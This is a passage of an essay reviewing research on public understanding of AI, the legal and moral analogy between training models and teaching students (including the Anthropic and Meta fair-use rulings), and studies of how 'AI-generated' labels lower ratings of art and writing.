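The metaphors also raise doubts about the Searchlight result. 45% of people said that a chatbot looks up answers in a database when they could choose from a list, but about 14% compared AI to a search engine or a library when they could say anything. The questions were different, and a metaphor isn't a statement of belief, but the gap suggests that many people have no settled view and choose the database because it sounds plausible. Such a belief should be easy to correct and is unlikely to be the basis of a firm moral objection.

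In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults what technology first came to mind when they thought of AI (*What do Americans think AI is?*, 2026). Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%, while robots and science fiction, including *The Terminator*, came to 8% and search engines to 3%. This is some evidence against the older suspicion that people judge AI by what they have seen in films, but it doesn't tell us how they think chatbots work.

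### People who know more about AI

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found, in cross-country data and six further studies, that people with lower AI literacy were typically more open to using AI. AI literacy here means knowledge of what AI is and how it works. If ignorance caused most objections to AI, people who knew less about it should have been less open to it. In an article published by Stuff (2025), the researchers say the pattern also holds between countries, in data from the market research company Ipsos covering 27 of them.

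Tully and colleagues attribute this to people who know little about AI being more likely to see it as magical, which makes them keener to use it. The metaphor study fits this explanation, since people who compared AI to a god or a brain trusted it more than others did. A good lesson in how AI works might therefore make some people like it less, because it would seem less magical to them.

However, Tully and colleagues found that differences in people's views of how ethical AI is did not explain the link. Someone who loses interest in chatbots after learning how they are trained may not have changed her mind about whether the training was fair.

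A little evidence about that judgment comes from people who build AI. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) reports that 64% of the AI practitioners surveyed opposed training on copyrighted work without explicit consent, compared with 90% of the public. The misunderstanding view predicts this lower figure, but practitioners' careers also benefit from easy access to data, and the sample was made up of volunteers recruited through mailing lists and social media. The 64% is more telling than the gap, because most of these people knew how training works and still objected.

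### Videos and lessons

Experiments can separate the effect of what people know from the effects of their jobs and interests. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 470 US adults without specialist knowledge to watch one of three videos or none. The videos, each under five minutes long, shared a short introduction to how language models learn from data. One then explained how the models produce text, another presented them as tools, and the third as companions with intentions. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions or feeling tired.

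People who watched the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, and everyone else gave 2.40. The effect appeared again nine months later with 604 new participants. The mechanism video didn't lower the ratings, probably because they were already low. Across all groups, people gave emotional capacities an average of 1.75, near the bottom of the scale.

Other surveys give a more mixed picture of how much mind people see in AI. *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions*, a September 2025 Verasight poll, found that 37% of 353 US adults said their main AI assistant probably or definitely had intentions, while 47% said it didn't. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that 20.2% of Americans agreed that generative AI can tell right from wrong, and 41.5% agreed that it can only do what humans tell it.

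People who watched the mechanism video did feel more positive about language models than people who saw no video, by half a point on a seven-point scale (4.98 against 4.48). This is the best experimental evidence here for the misunderstanding view, but it is weak because Chen and colleagues asked only about general feelings, using a single question.

A more thorough lesson produced a different result. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), participants played the part of a language model during training. They predicted tokens, imitated example answers and chose between pairs of responses, while an on-screen score rose or fell with each choice. A comparison group watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI. The final sample was 274 US adults.

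The role-players rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 on a scale from 10 to 70, against 51.4 for the comparison group (a Cohen's d of about 0.6). These were self-ratings, and the Rutgers survey shows that people's confidence can far exceed their knowledge. But the role-players also had 42% lower odds of complying when a chatbot then tried to get them to donate to charity, hand over money for no stated reason or book a particular hotel.

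Trust in AI fell in both groups, from 5.13 to 4.70 among the role-players and from 4.91 to 4.54 among those who watched the history video. The difference between the two drops was not statistically significant, so understanding training in detail seems to have affected trust no more than watching the history video did. Fan and colleagues suggest that trust fell because both lessons covered AI's limitations.

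The study that comes closest to addressing a moral question, *Pilot Study on Student Public Opinion Regarding GAI* (Lamberti, Kim and Lawrence, 2026), is far too small to answer it. Students on an introductory computing course were given the same questions before and after a video, but only 3 of the 68 enrolled let the researchers use their answers. After the video, one of the three switched to saying it is okay to use AI to make art in the style of a dead artist, and none changed their answer about living artists. Even if the video could persuade half of all students, there would be a one in eight chance of seeing no change among three. The researchers advise against putting much weight on the results.

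### From a database to stolen goods

The database picture could make training look worse. Suppose a company trains a chatbot on Ruth's novel without asking her, and her neighbour Tom thinks chatbots look up their answers. Tom will assume that the company keeps the novel on its servers and sells material from it whenever a customer wants a story like Ruth's. He will see the company as something like a shop selling stolen goods, which does wrong with every sale and should give the goods back.

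If Tom then learns that a model keeps little of most books, he has less reason to call each answer a new theft. He can also see that deleting the company's copy of the novel wouldn't undo the training. He may still think the company should have asked her.

But libraries store other people's work, and few people consider that theft. In the metaphor study, people who compared AI to a library tended to trust it more. Tom condemns the company because he also believes it had no right to take the book.

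No one seems to have tested whether people actually reason as Tom does. Chen and colleagues and Fan and colleagues changed what people knew about language models, but neither team asked them whether training on other people's work is wrong. If 90% of the public object to training without consent and 45% hold the database picture, at least half of the objectors don't hold it, which suggests that it can't explain every objection. This is only a rough guide, because the two figures come from different surveys of different populations. The Searchlight data is public and the survey also covered attitudes to AI, so anyone could check whether the people who chose the database are more hostile to AI than the rest.

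An experiment would be better, and it wouldn't be difficult. If a lesson had only a small effect (d = 0.2) on whether people think the company wronged Ruth, researchers would need about 400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting it. Fan and colleagues recruited 313 people online in two days.

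## Whether training a machine is like teaching a person

Someone who convinces Tom that the chatbot doesn't keep Ruth's novel in a database may well add that it learned from the novel as a student would, and that students don't need Ruth's permission to learn from her book. If this comparison is sound, the complaint that the company should have asked her is much weaker. Legal scholars were arguing about the comparison before ChatGPT existed, and in June 2025 two federal judges in California took opposite views of it within two days.

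### Cats, stop signs and songs

In *Fair Learning*, Lemley and Casey (2021) contrast machine learning with older software, which followed rules engineers wrote by hand. A program that learns to recognise cats works out its own rules by guessing at one picture after another and improving with each success or failure. Lemley and Casey think people learn in much the same way. But they concede that machines are "remarkably slow learners" and may need millions or even billions of examples.

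Lemley and Casey think fair use should usually cover copying by a learner, human or machine, who wants only a work's ideas and facts, which copyright leaves free, and not its expression. A developer who copies photographs of stop signs wants a program that can recognise stop signs and doesn't care how the photographer lit them. Similarly, researchers at the oil company Texaco photocopied journal articles for the science, not the prose. Lemley and Casey add that you have no claim against a new artist who learns from your song and writes a better one, and that it isn't obvious why you should have one against a machine.

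They also think fair use becomes a much harder question if a developer trains a system to write songs in the style of Ariana Grande, because the developer then wants to use her expression. This matters more now than it did in 2021, because chatbots and image generators mostly produce expression. Anthropic, for example, wanted books for their good writing. The stop sign argument therefore doesn't help much against a novelist, but the song argument still does, since young novelists also read novels to learn how to write well.

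### Bartz v. Anthropic

The authors Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on the fair use question in *Order on Fair Use* (2025). The authors themselves argued that training Claude's models on their books was like training a person to read and write, and that they should therefore be able to forbid it.

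Alsup accepted the comparison but drew the opposite conclusion. He wrote that people may have to pay to get a book, but it "would be unthinkable" to charge them each time they reread it, remember it or draw on it in their own writing. He also reasoned that someone who memorised the modern classics and wrote in a blend of their styles would not break copyright law. When the authors warned of an explosion of competing books, he replied that they could make the same complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well.

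Alsup assumed that the models had memorised the authors' books almost word for word. But Anthropic had put filtering software between the models and the public, and the authors didn't claim that any user had received copied text. Alsup said the case would be different if users had. He found that training was fair use on these facts, largely because it was highly "transformative", a legal term for copying that gives a work a new purpose or character.

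Judge Alsup ruled separately on Anthropic's book collection. Anthropic had downloaded over seven million copies of books from pirate sites. Later it spent many millions of dollars on printed books, often second-hand, which its contractors cut apart, scanned and threw away. Alsup held that the scanning was fair use, because each scan replaced a paper copy that Anthropic owned and nobody outside the company received one. He did not excuse the pirated copies, because Anthropic could have bought the books and it kept the files "forever", even those it had decided never to use for training. He added that buying a book later would not excuse the earlier theft. He ordered a trial over the pirated copies, but Anthropic settled with the authors before it took place.

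The student comparison supports both parts of this ruling, because a medical student may use everything she learns from a textbook but may not steal the textbook.

### Kadrey v. Meta

Thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman and the novelist Junot Díaz, sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. Meta had considered spending up to $100 million on licences but found the negotiations difficult and took the books from pirate collections instead. Judge Vincent Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided the case in his *Order Denying the Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025).

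Meta won, but Chhabria said that training on protected works without permission will probably be illegal in most cases. He gave the most weight to the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market, and called Alsup's comparison to schoolchildren an "inapt analogy". Teaching children to write, he said, is nothing like building a product that lets one person turn out countless competing works with very little time or creativity. He called the harm market dilution, and suggested that AI-written books probably won't hurt sales of Agatha Christie but could keep the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed.

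The thirteen authors lost because they hardly argued this point and offered no evidence for it. Meta's expert had found no discernible effect on their sales after the release of Llama 3. Neither side's experts could get Llama to reproduce more than about 50 words of their books. One Llama model had memorised *Harry Potter*, but J.K. Rowling was not among the plaintiffs. The ruling binds only these thirteen people, and Chhabria wrote that it doesn't make Meta's training lawful in general.

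| Question | Bartz v. Anthropic | Kadrey v. Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Was the training transformative? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it count against the company that authors lost fees for licensing their books as training data? | No | No |
| Does a flood of competing works count against it? | No | Yes, but these authors offered no evidence of one |
| How should a court judge downloads from pirate collections? | Separately from training, and fair use did not cover Anthropic's pirated library | In light of the purpose, which here was training, so fair use covered Meta's |

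Some law professors who supported the authors had argued that a model reads as a person does, so Meta had used the books for their ordinary purpose and had done nothing transformative. Chhabria disagreed, because people don't read by predicting missing words billions or trillions of times. This difference helped Meta, so a company may do better in court by stressing how little its model resembles a reader, even though the resemblance makes training sound innocent to everyone else.

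### Cases still open in late 2026

Two trial judges made these decisions, and other courts don't have to follow them. In an earlier case, *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, a judge in Delaware had rejected fair use for a company that trained a legal search tool on a competitor's material. Alsup considered that case different because the tool searched for existing court opinions and did not write anything new. *Ross* was already on appeal when he ruled.

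The largest dispute is in New York, where The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 and other publishers have also brought claims. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the publishers' claims cover 10.8 million works and that the judge had not ruled on fair use as of 2 November 2026. Lemley and Casey put the maximum award under the Copyright Act's fixed scale at $150,000 per work, which would come to $1.62 trillion for 10.8 million works. A court is unlikely to award anything close to that amount, but it helps explain why both sides are fighting so hard.

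The US government has sided with OpenAI and Microsoft, telling the judge that training on copyrighted texts shouldn't expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. The publishers replied that the companies want to be free to copy entire articles, Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments* reports.

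The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked to file a brief supporting neither side. As Rijo describes the brief, the foundation accepts that training was probably fair use but argues that ChatGPT's practice of fetching web pages and reproducing them in its answers probably isn't. Charlesworth (2025), who thinks all four fair use factors weigh against AI companies, also objects to this practice. The student comparison doesn't justify it, because a student who copies an article into her exam answer hasn't learned from it.

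### Copies, scale and speed

Critics of the comparison point to several differences between a student and a model. Some are about how each learns, and others would remain even if both learned in exactly the same way. To separate the two kinds, we can ask whether Ruth would still have a complaint if neuroscientists discovered that people learn to write by predicting the next word and adjusting the connections in their brains.

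One proposed difference is that "humans read; AI systems copy" (*Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, 2026). This is true of the files used for training. Anthropic copied each book it selected so many times that it said even estimating the number would be impractical. Copying matters legally, but it is hard to see why it is wrong in itself. A blind student who scans a book she has bought, so that software can read it aloud, copies every page and wrongs nobody. Ruth has better reasons to worry about what happens to the copies. The company might keep them for other purposes, or the model might recite her chapters to people who would otherwise have bought them. If the company deletes its files and the model can't recite anything, the copying alone seems a weak ground for complaint.

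Scale complicates the comparison between training a machine and teaching a person. *Unsettled Law* (2024) points out that even someone who copied every book they ever read would rarely copy more than a few thousand. A person who reads a book a week for 60 years reads 3,120, so it would take more than 2,200 such people to read as many books as Anthropic pirated. *Copyright and the Training of Human Authors and Generative Machines* (Brauneis, 2024) argues that copyright leaves reading free, but that its rules assume readers with human limits. Training probably exceeds those limits, so Brauneis doubts that developers should benefit from a freedom designed for people.

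The scale of training is a good reason to reconsider the rules, but it doesn't show that anyone has wronged Ruth. Reading doesn't use a book up, so training on a million other books takes nothing more from her. Scale even weakens her individual claim, since one novel among seven million contributes very little to the model. But it strengthens the claim of authors as a group, because the company would have a much worse product without their books.

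The Copyright Alliance's *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message* calls the schoolchildren analogy "absurd", citing speed as well as scale. Speed doesn't seem wrong in itself either, and it matters mostly because of its effect on the market. If a gifted student read Ruth's novel on Friday and finished a better one by Monday, Ruth might be annoyed, but she couldn't say the student had cheated.

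### Paying for books

Brauneis argues that the comparison leaves out how people get the works they learn from. Copyright law gives no general exemption for learning. Novelists can borrow from libraries, buy second-hand and read websites that carry advertising, but they still pay, directly or indirectly, for most of what they read. A developer who wants to be treated like a student should expect to pay too.

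In *Unfair Learning*, Atkinson (2026) argues that every reason for treating AI training as fair use applies at least as well to human beings. If a company may copy any book because its model will learn from it, a teenager may do the same, and almost nobody would have to pay for a book again. In the University of Akron's *If AI Can Pirate the Internet, Why Can’t You?*, he asks what legal argument would stop the rest of us from copying too.

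The challenge has less force against Alsup's ruling than against Chhabria's. Alsup held Anthropic to much the same rule as a student, who may learn what she likes from a book she got lawfully. Chhabria treated Meta's downloads as fair use because they were for training, which he found to be fair use. A student who downloads a pirated novel to learn how to write her own could also say that her purpose is transformative. Chhabria could answer that a model serves far more people than one student does, but then the company is getting better treatment than a person would, which the comparison with a person can't justify.

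Payment would matter just as much if models and brains learned in the same way, because it doesn't depend on what happens inside the learner. But it may not help Ruth much. If Anthropic buys her novel second-hand for $5, it has paid as a student would have to, and she receives nothing. To get more, she needs a reason why a company should pay more than a student does. *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* proposes a separate right to license works for AI training, so that authors can claim a share of the revenue.

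Lemley and Casey thought licensing was unrealistic because a training set can include millions of works with thousands of owners. They argued that giving owners a veto would stop the training and leave the authors unpaid. Chhabria called the idea that rulings against the companies would stop the technology "ridiculous". He said the companies expect to earn billions, so if they need the books they will find a way to pay for them.

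### Competing with the writers a model learned from

Losing readers to a rival doesn't normally mean the rival has wronged you. Imagine a publisher that hires 10,000 fast ghostwriters, who have all read a lot of romance novels, and floods the shops with cheap romances. Established novelists could lose their living, and a government might have good reason to help them, but few people would say the ghostwriters stole from them. Chhabria's concern is closer to the government's than to the novelists'. He thinks that copyright exists to keep people writing, and that a flood of AI books could give them less reason to.

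We also need to separate the harm AI does from the harm done by training it on protected books. Chhabria pointed out that the right comparison is between a model trained on copyrighted books and one trained without them. If a model trained only on Dickens and other old books could flood the romance market just as well, using Ruth's novel caused little of the damage. He thinks such a model would write noticeably worse, but the plaintiffs gave him no evidence of this.

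Some dispute that market dilution is a legal harm. *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training* calls the theory unconstitutional when it rests only on new works sharing a genre with old ones, and says courts should value technological progress as highly as creative work. The Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025) argues that, on the evidence so far, AI tends to assist people in research and creative work more than it replaces them.

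### Who benefits from the learning

A student is a person, and learning is good for her. That is a large part of why it sounds outrageous to charge her for remembering a book, since she would be paying for what goes on in her own mind. Charging a company for training data doesn't threaten anyone's freedom to think. I can support letting children learn from any book they like without thinking that Meta should have the same privilege.

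Computers lack the feelings that people can't help having when they read, and some argue that this makes training a "non-expressive" use that copyright should leave alone. Brauneis disagrees, because copyright protects what a work teaches as well as the pleasure it gives, and someone who learns from a book without enjoying it shouldn't pay less for it. He also thinks that a computer's processing is fundamentally different from reading because the computer feels nothing, which is another reason not to give it a reader's freedom.

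The best reply is that people benefit from models too. Chhabria noted that a tool anyone can use might multiply creative work in a way that teaching one person can't. This is a serious reason to allow training, but people who claim this public benefit should have to show that it is large enough, which the student doesn't have to do. This difference would remain after the neuroscientists' discovery, unless the models turned out to have interests of their own.

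### What writers and artists say

Creators differ over the comparison. The writers who sued in *Bartz* argued that training a machine is like training a person and needs permission. The Authors Guild, an organisation of American writers, rejects the comparison and welcomed Chhabria's criticism of Alsup. On the other side, Rijo lists the author Kevin Kelly, the composer Michael Wall and the Authors Alliance among those who filed briefs supporting OpenAI's fair use defence.

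An artist quoted in *Unlocking Fair Use in the Generative AI Supply Chain* (2024) said that AI art had put them off uploading more work and "made me think about all the years I spent learning art." The artist seems less concerned with what the machine copied than with the years of practice it didn't need, and a licence fee wouldn't address that concern.

Other creators may care more about money. All thirteen plaintiffs in *Kadrey* said they would be open to licensing their books for training, and several used chatbots for things like recipes and research. That fits the bargain view, though people suing for damages have a reason to say their work is for sale. None of this shows what most creators think, because organisations and people in lawsuits are not a random sample.

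### Testing the comparison on the public

The survey in which 90% of the public opposed training AI on copyrighted work without explicit consent is hard to interpret without knowing how many people would object to a person learning from the same works. Presumably far fewer would, but the two cases differ in so many ways that we couldn't infer from the gap which difference people care about. A vignette experiment could keep the learning the same and vary only whether the learner is a person or a machine.

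In one version of the story, Clara buys 300 romance novels second-hand, studies them for two years, and then publishes a new romance every month. In the other, a computer program does all of this with the same books. Both versions say that the learner can't recite a page of any of the books. Participants rate from 1 to 7 how much anyone has wronged the novelists.

The word "program" may make people think of a large company, so the researchers should vary the owner as well, which makes four groups. Clara could work for herself or for a publisher that keeps the profits, and the program could belong to a hobbyist or to the same publisher. The researchers should also ask participants what they think happened to the 300 books, since many will assume that the program stores them whatever the story says.

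If people judge Clara and the program alike, their objections to real training are probably about things like piracy, scale or lost income, which developers and lawmakers could address. If they judge the program more harshly, they care whether the learner is a person or a machine. That could be a reflex against machines, as the conviction view suggests, or a considered belief that only people have a right to learn freely. Asking participants for their reasons would help, but people don't always know why they object.

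Detecting a small gap between any two of these groups would again take about 400 people in each. Testing whether the gap depends on who owns the learner would take about 800 in each of the four groups, if the gap changes by an equally small amount.

A second experiment could test the effect of scale. No one would believe a story in which Clara reads seven million books, but a chain of writing schools could have thousands of students who read that many between them and publish thousands of novels a year. If people object to the program but not to schools operating at the same scale, scale can't be their only reason.

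## How people judge the creativity of AI work

People may enjoy an image generator's pictures or find them empty, whatever they think of how the company trained it. So researchers usually study reactions to AI work separately from opinions about training.

People often like machine-made work as much as human work, or more, when they don't know a machine made it. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 230 readers rated ten poems without knowing who had written them. ChatGPT's poems averaged 5.30 out of 7, while those by Shakespeare, Emily Dickinson and three other poets averaged 4.18.

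The AI label penalty is the drop in a work's ratings when people believe that an AI made it. *Defending humankind* reports four label experiments with 1,708 participants in all. Participants thought the same work less creative and felt less awe at it when the label said that an AI had made it. In the third experiment, according to PsyPost's *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable* (2023), an AI had made both paintings, but participants still felt less awe at the one with the AI label.

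### Paintings and music

De Rooij (2025), in *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, pooled the results of experiments of this kind in a meta-analysis. Dolan (2026) reports in *Bias against AI art is so deep* that de Rooij collected 191 effect sizes from experiments published between January 2017 and September 2024. One experiment can supply several effect sizes, such as one for beauty and one for creativity. De Rooij's three main estimates draw on 159 effect sizes and cover different parts of looking at art.

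| What participants judged | Studies | Effect sizes | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic visual qualities, such as colour | 6 | 16 | Small |
| Feelings and value, such as beauty, awe and liking | 27 | 94 | Small |
| Meaning, such as profundity, creativity and skill | 26 | 49 | Moderate |

All three penalties are statistically significant. If "small" here means a Cohen's d of about 0.2, a person who saw the human label would give a higher rating than a person who saw the AI label about 56% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. The result for colour is the most surprising and is based on the fewest studies. People may see duller colours, or they may rate a picture lower on every question once they have decided they don't like it.

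The penalty was larger among older participants and in online studies than in laboratories and galleries. Compared with abstract art, pictures of recognisable things had a smaller penalty for meaning but a larger one for emotion. Even after de Rooij accounted for factors like these, the studies' results differed by more than chance would explain. The averages are therefore a poor guide to how visitors to a particular exhibition would react. De Rooij doubts that the bias is a fixed feature of how people respond to art.

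De Rooij told Dolan that resistance to AI art may fade, as resistance to photography did. Younger people object to AI art less, but this is only weak evidence that resistance will fade, because they may object more as they get older. De Rooij also said that many of the studies presented AI as an artist working alone. Artists normally use it as a material, so the studies may exaggerate how much lower people would rate real AI art.

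In music, the effect of an AI label also varies by genre. *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music*, a review, describes an experiment in which listeners liked classical pieces less when they thought an AI had composed them. The label had no consistent effect on how much they liked electronic music, perhaps because people already expect machines to be involved in it.

### Stories

The penalty for AI work is most persistent in creative writing. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General*, reports 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, run between March 2023 and June 2024. An AI label lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*.

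*People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes researchers' attempts to remove the penalty that readers give stories they believe an AI wrote. The researchers switched between first and third person, replaced human characters with aliens, animals and robots, and asked some readers to judge coherence instead of artistry. They gave the program a name and a gender, and had people read articles about AI's impressive intellectual or emotional abilities before reading a story. None of these changes reliably reduced the penalty. It appeared even when the researchers told readers that an AI had written prize-winning stories by human writers.

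A much smaller experiment, *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, June 2026), seemed to contradict this. Anthropic's Claude wrote two stories of about 200 words, and each participant read one of them. The story was credited to "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer", credited to Claude, or shown without an author. The researchers kept the 254 people who passed checks on whether they had understood the story and noticed the author. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no label. None of these differences was statistically significant.

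The two sets of results are closer than they look. The gap of 0.20 points between the human and AI labels is about 4% of the human score, not far below the 6.2% that Raj and colleagues found. It corresponds to a d of about 0.14, and a study would need around 800 people in each group to detect such a small effect reliably. Todasco and Cesare had about 80, and they acknowledge that their study could miss small effects. But their unlabelled stories scored slightly lower than those labelled as Claude's, which is hard to explain if an AI label puts readers off.

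### Rating one work or choosing between two

Results also conflict because researchers ask the question in different ways. Jacobs, Pazhoohi and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated Art*, had 250 people rate single works and another 102 choose between two works. The two methods gave conflicting results. People tended to prefer human art when they had to choose, and the researchers concluded that ratings of single works may not be sensitive enough to detect this preference reliably.

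Someone who likes a human painting very slightly more than an AI one might give both a 5 on a seven-point scale, which hides the preference. If they have to pick one, they will pick the human painting, but their choice doesn't show how slight the preference is. When 60 people in 100 choose the human painting, those 60 may strongly prefer it or see hardly any difference. A study that uses ratings could therefore report no penalty for AI work, and one that makes people choose could report a clear preference for human work, even if their participants had exactly the same opinions.

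*Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* found a considerably weaker penalty for AI art when participants didn't compare it directly with human art. It also found that people rated human-labelled art as more creative after they had seen AI-labelled art. So part of the gap in side-by-side comparisons may come from people raising their ratings of human work rather than lowering their ratings of AI work.

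*Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence* (2025) found that people who had to choose between paired human and AI-generated works preferred the AI-generated ones.

*The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026) tested how authorship labels affect people's choices between human and AI writing. It used *Exercises in Style*, in which the French writer Raymond Queneau tells one dull story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. GPT-4 retold the story in 30 of those styles, and 556 people chose whether its version or Queneau's matched each style better. Without labels, they chose GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time. This fell to 47.8% with correct labels and rose to 61.5% when the labels were swapped so that GPT-4's version carried Queneau's name, a difference of 13.7 percentage points. Some of that difference may be due to Queneau's fame.

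### Effort

One proposed cause of the penalty is that people value work that took a long time. Todasco and Cesare asked participants how long the author had spent on the 200-word story. The typical guess was 148 minutes when the story was credited to J. Taylor and 6 minutes when the same story was credited to Claude. Among people who saw the AI label, those who guessed a longer time also enjoyed the story more (a correlation of 0.37, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

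However, the label cut readers' estimates of the writing time by 96% and hardly changed their ratings. If beliefs about effort strongly affected enjoyment, such a large drop should have lowered the ratings more. The correlation may instead arise because readers who enjoyed a story concluded that someone must have worked hard on it. A better test would tell all readers that the same person wrote the story, but tell some that it took her an afternoon and others that it took a month.

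### Experience and intention

Another explanation is that people want the work to come from a mind with something to express. In Wu and Holmes's *Is there a "mind" behind the music?* (2026), people who believed that instrumental music was AI-generated were less likely to imagine a story while listening, and the stories they did imagine were less engaging. This happened even when a person had composed the music. The result fits de Rooij's finding that the penalty is largest for meaning.

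Raj and colleagues found that perceived authenticity accounted for the penalty better than the other factors they measured, including effort and emotional depth. But "inauthentic" may be little more than another way for readers to say that a machine wrote it, in which case the finding doesn't explain much.

Evidence from creators is more helpful, because they know how much work they did. *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg, 2026) compared how people felt about creative work they had done with and without AI, in three experiments with 651 participants. People found their AI-assisted work less authentic and felt that it contained less of their love. The difference in love statistically accounted for part of the difference in authenticity, even after controlling for effort and quality. So effort alone is unlikely to explain why creators find their AI-assisted work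 less authentic, though audiences may be different.

### Human uniqueness

Another explanation is that people rate AI art lower to protect the belief that only humans are creative. *Defending humankind* argues that AI art threatens this belief, and in its third experiment only participants who held the belief strongly rated AI art lower.

But people can believe in human uniqueness without being defensive. If Maria thinks creativity requires feelings, she will give an AI painting a low creativity score for the same reason she would give a low score to a sunset. To show that she is being defensive, researchers need evidence that the painting threatens her. Raj and colleagues measured this kind of threat in two of their experiments, and it did not explain the penalty.

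### What people think "AI-generated" means

People may also assume that AI did more of the work than it did. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments on news headlines with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labeling a headline "AI-generated" lowered people's belief in it and their willingness to share it, whether it was true or false and whether a person or ChatGPT had written it. The effect was 2.66 percentage points, compared with 9.33 for labeling a headline as false.

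In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants what the label meant. The penalty disappeared when they said AI had written a first draft or only polished the text. It remained when they said AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, and when they gave no explanation. People seem to assume full automation unless told otherwise. This is good evidence for the misunderstanding view, though it concerns headlines, not training.

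The same correction doesn't work for fiction. When Raj and colleagues told readers that a person had written a story with AI as a tool, the readers judged it as harshly as a story by AI alone. Perhaps a human editor is enough for a headline because people mainly want it to be accurate, but they may want a story to come from someone's experience, which an editor can't add afterwards.

### People who love an AI picture

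Outside experiments, art often has no reliable label, and people have to guess whether a human made it. In 2024 the blog Astral Codex Ten showed its readers 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated, and asked which ones a human had made and which one they liked best. More than 11,000 people took the test, and the median score was 60%.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng analysed the answers in October 2026. People thought a human had made their favourite picture 76.6% of the time, while other people thought this about the same pictures 54.6% of the time. After adjusting for how human each picture looked to everyone and how often each person answered "human", the researchers found that people were 22.1 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made if it was their favourite. The difference was about the same for AI-generated and human-made pictures.

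Even among respondents with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI-generated picture as their favourite, and 80% of that group thought a person had made it. The blog's readers are not typical of the public, and its author had chosen pictures without obvious AI mistakes, so these percentages may not hold elsewhere.

There are at least two ways to explain the pattern. People may enjoy a picture more because they think a person made it, as with the label penalty, except that here no label tells them who did. Or they may take their enjoyment as evidence that a person made it. The poetry data give some support to the second explanation, because readers rated each poem before they guessed who wrote it, and each extra point in the rating made a "human" guess 11.5 percentage points more likely. But readers may already have suspected who wrote a poem while reading it, so the order of the questions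 doesn't settle which explanation is right.

If people do assume that pictures they enjoy were made by humans, a low opinion of AI art could be hard to correct through experience, because they will remember mostly bad pictures as AI-made.

### Language models have a larger penalty

Haverals and Martin also gave the Queneau task to 13 language models. The models chose GPT-4's version 49.4% of the time without labels, 29.8% with correct labels and 64.1% with swapped labels. Swapping the labels thus shifted the models' choices by 34.3 points, two and a half times the shift in people's choices, and every model's shift was larger than the human one. Queneau's fame can't be the reason, because the results were similar when the labels were only "AI-authored" and "Human-authored".

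The models' explanations often changed with the labels. Queneau's translator wrote the Cockney version in heavy phonetic spelling, which one model described as a "deep commitment" to the accent. When the labels were swapped, another model called the same text "nearly incomprehensible."

Small samples suggest that labels influence people less when they have a clear rule to check. One exercise bans the letter "e", and GPT-4 broke the ban nine times. Only 6 of 33 people chose GPT-4's version when they thought a human had written it, compared with 12 of the 31 who saw the correct label. The models, by contrast, chose it more often under the human label.

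Haverals and Martin think the models picked up this bias from human writing and from the human preferences used in fine-tuning. If they are right, a judge with no pride to protect can still penalize work labeled as AI-made, just by copying what others say about AI art. Some people may have learned the bias the same way. Developers now use language models to score creative writing, so a label in the text could distort the score. The experiments ran in 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

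### Ratings and views on training

Some of the penalty may be a protest against training on artists' work. Someone who thinks an image generator is built on theft might well give its pictures low marks, and Todasco and Cesare found that people with negative attitudes to AI were less willing to recommend a story with an AI label. But a general attitude to AI mixes moral objections with matters of taste. Chen, Zhu and Zheng note that the blog's survey had the same problem.

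Training may not be the main cause. Altay and Gilardi found no penalty for using a model to polish a headline, even though that model learned from the same articles as one that writes the whole story. Carson and colleagues also cite research in which people preferred handmade objects to machine-made ones, even when the handmade ones worked less well. Factory machines don't learn from anyone's work, so people can dislike machine-made things for reasons other than training. *Beyond ethics and aesthetics* argues that worries about appropriation and copyright don't explain the full range of reactions to AI art.

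Researchers could test this by adding a third label to the usual "human" and "AI" ones, which would say that the AI had learned only from artists who agreed and were paid. If people rated pictures with this label as highly as those labeled human, the penalty would be mostly about consent and payment. If they rated them as low as those with the ordinary AI label, better terms for artists might satisfy people's sense of justice without making them like the art any more.

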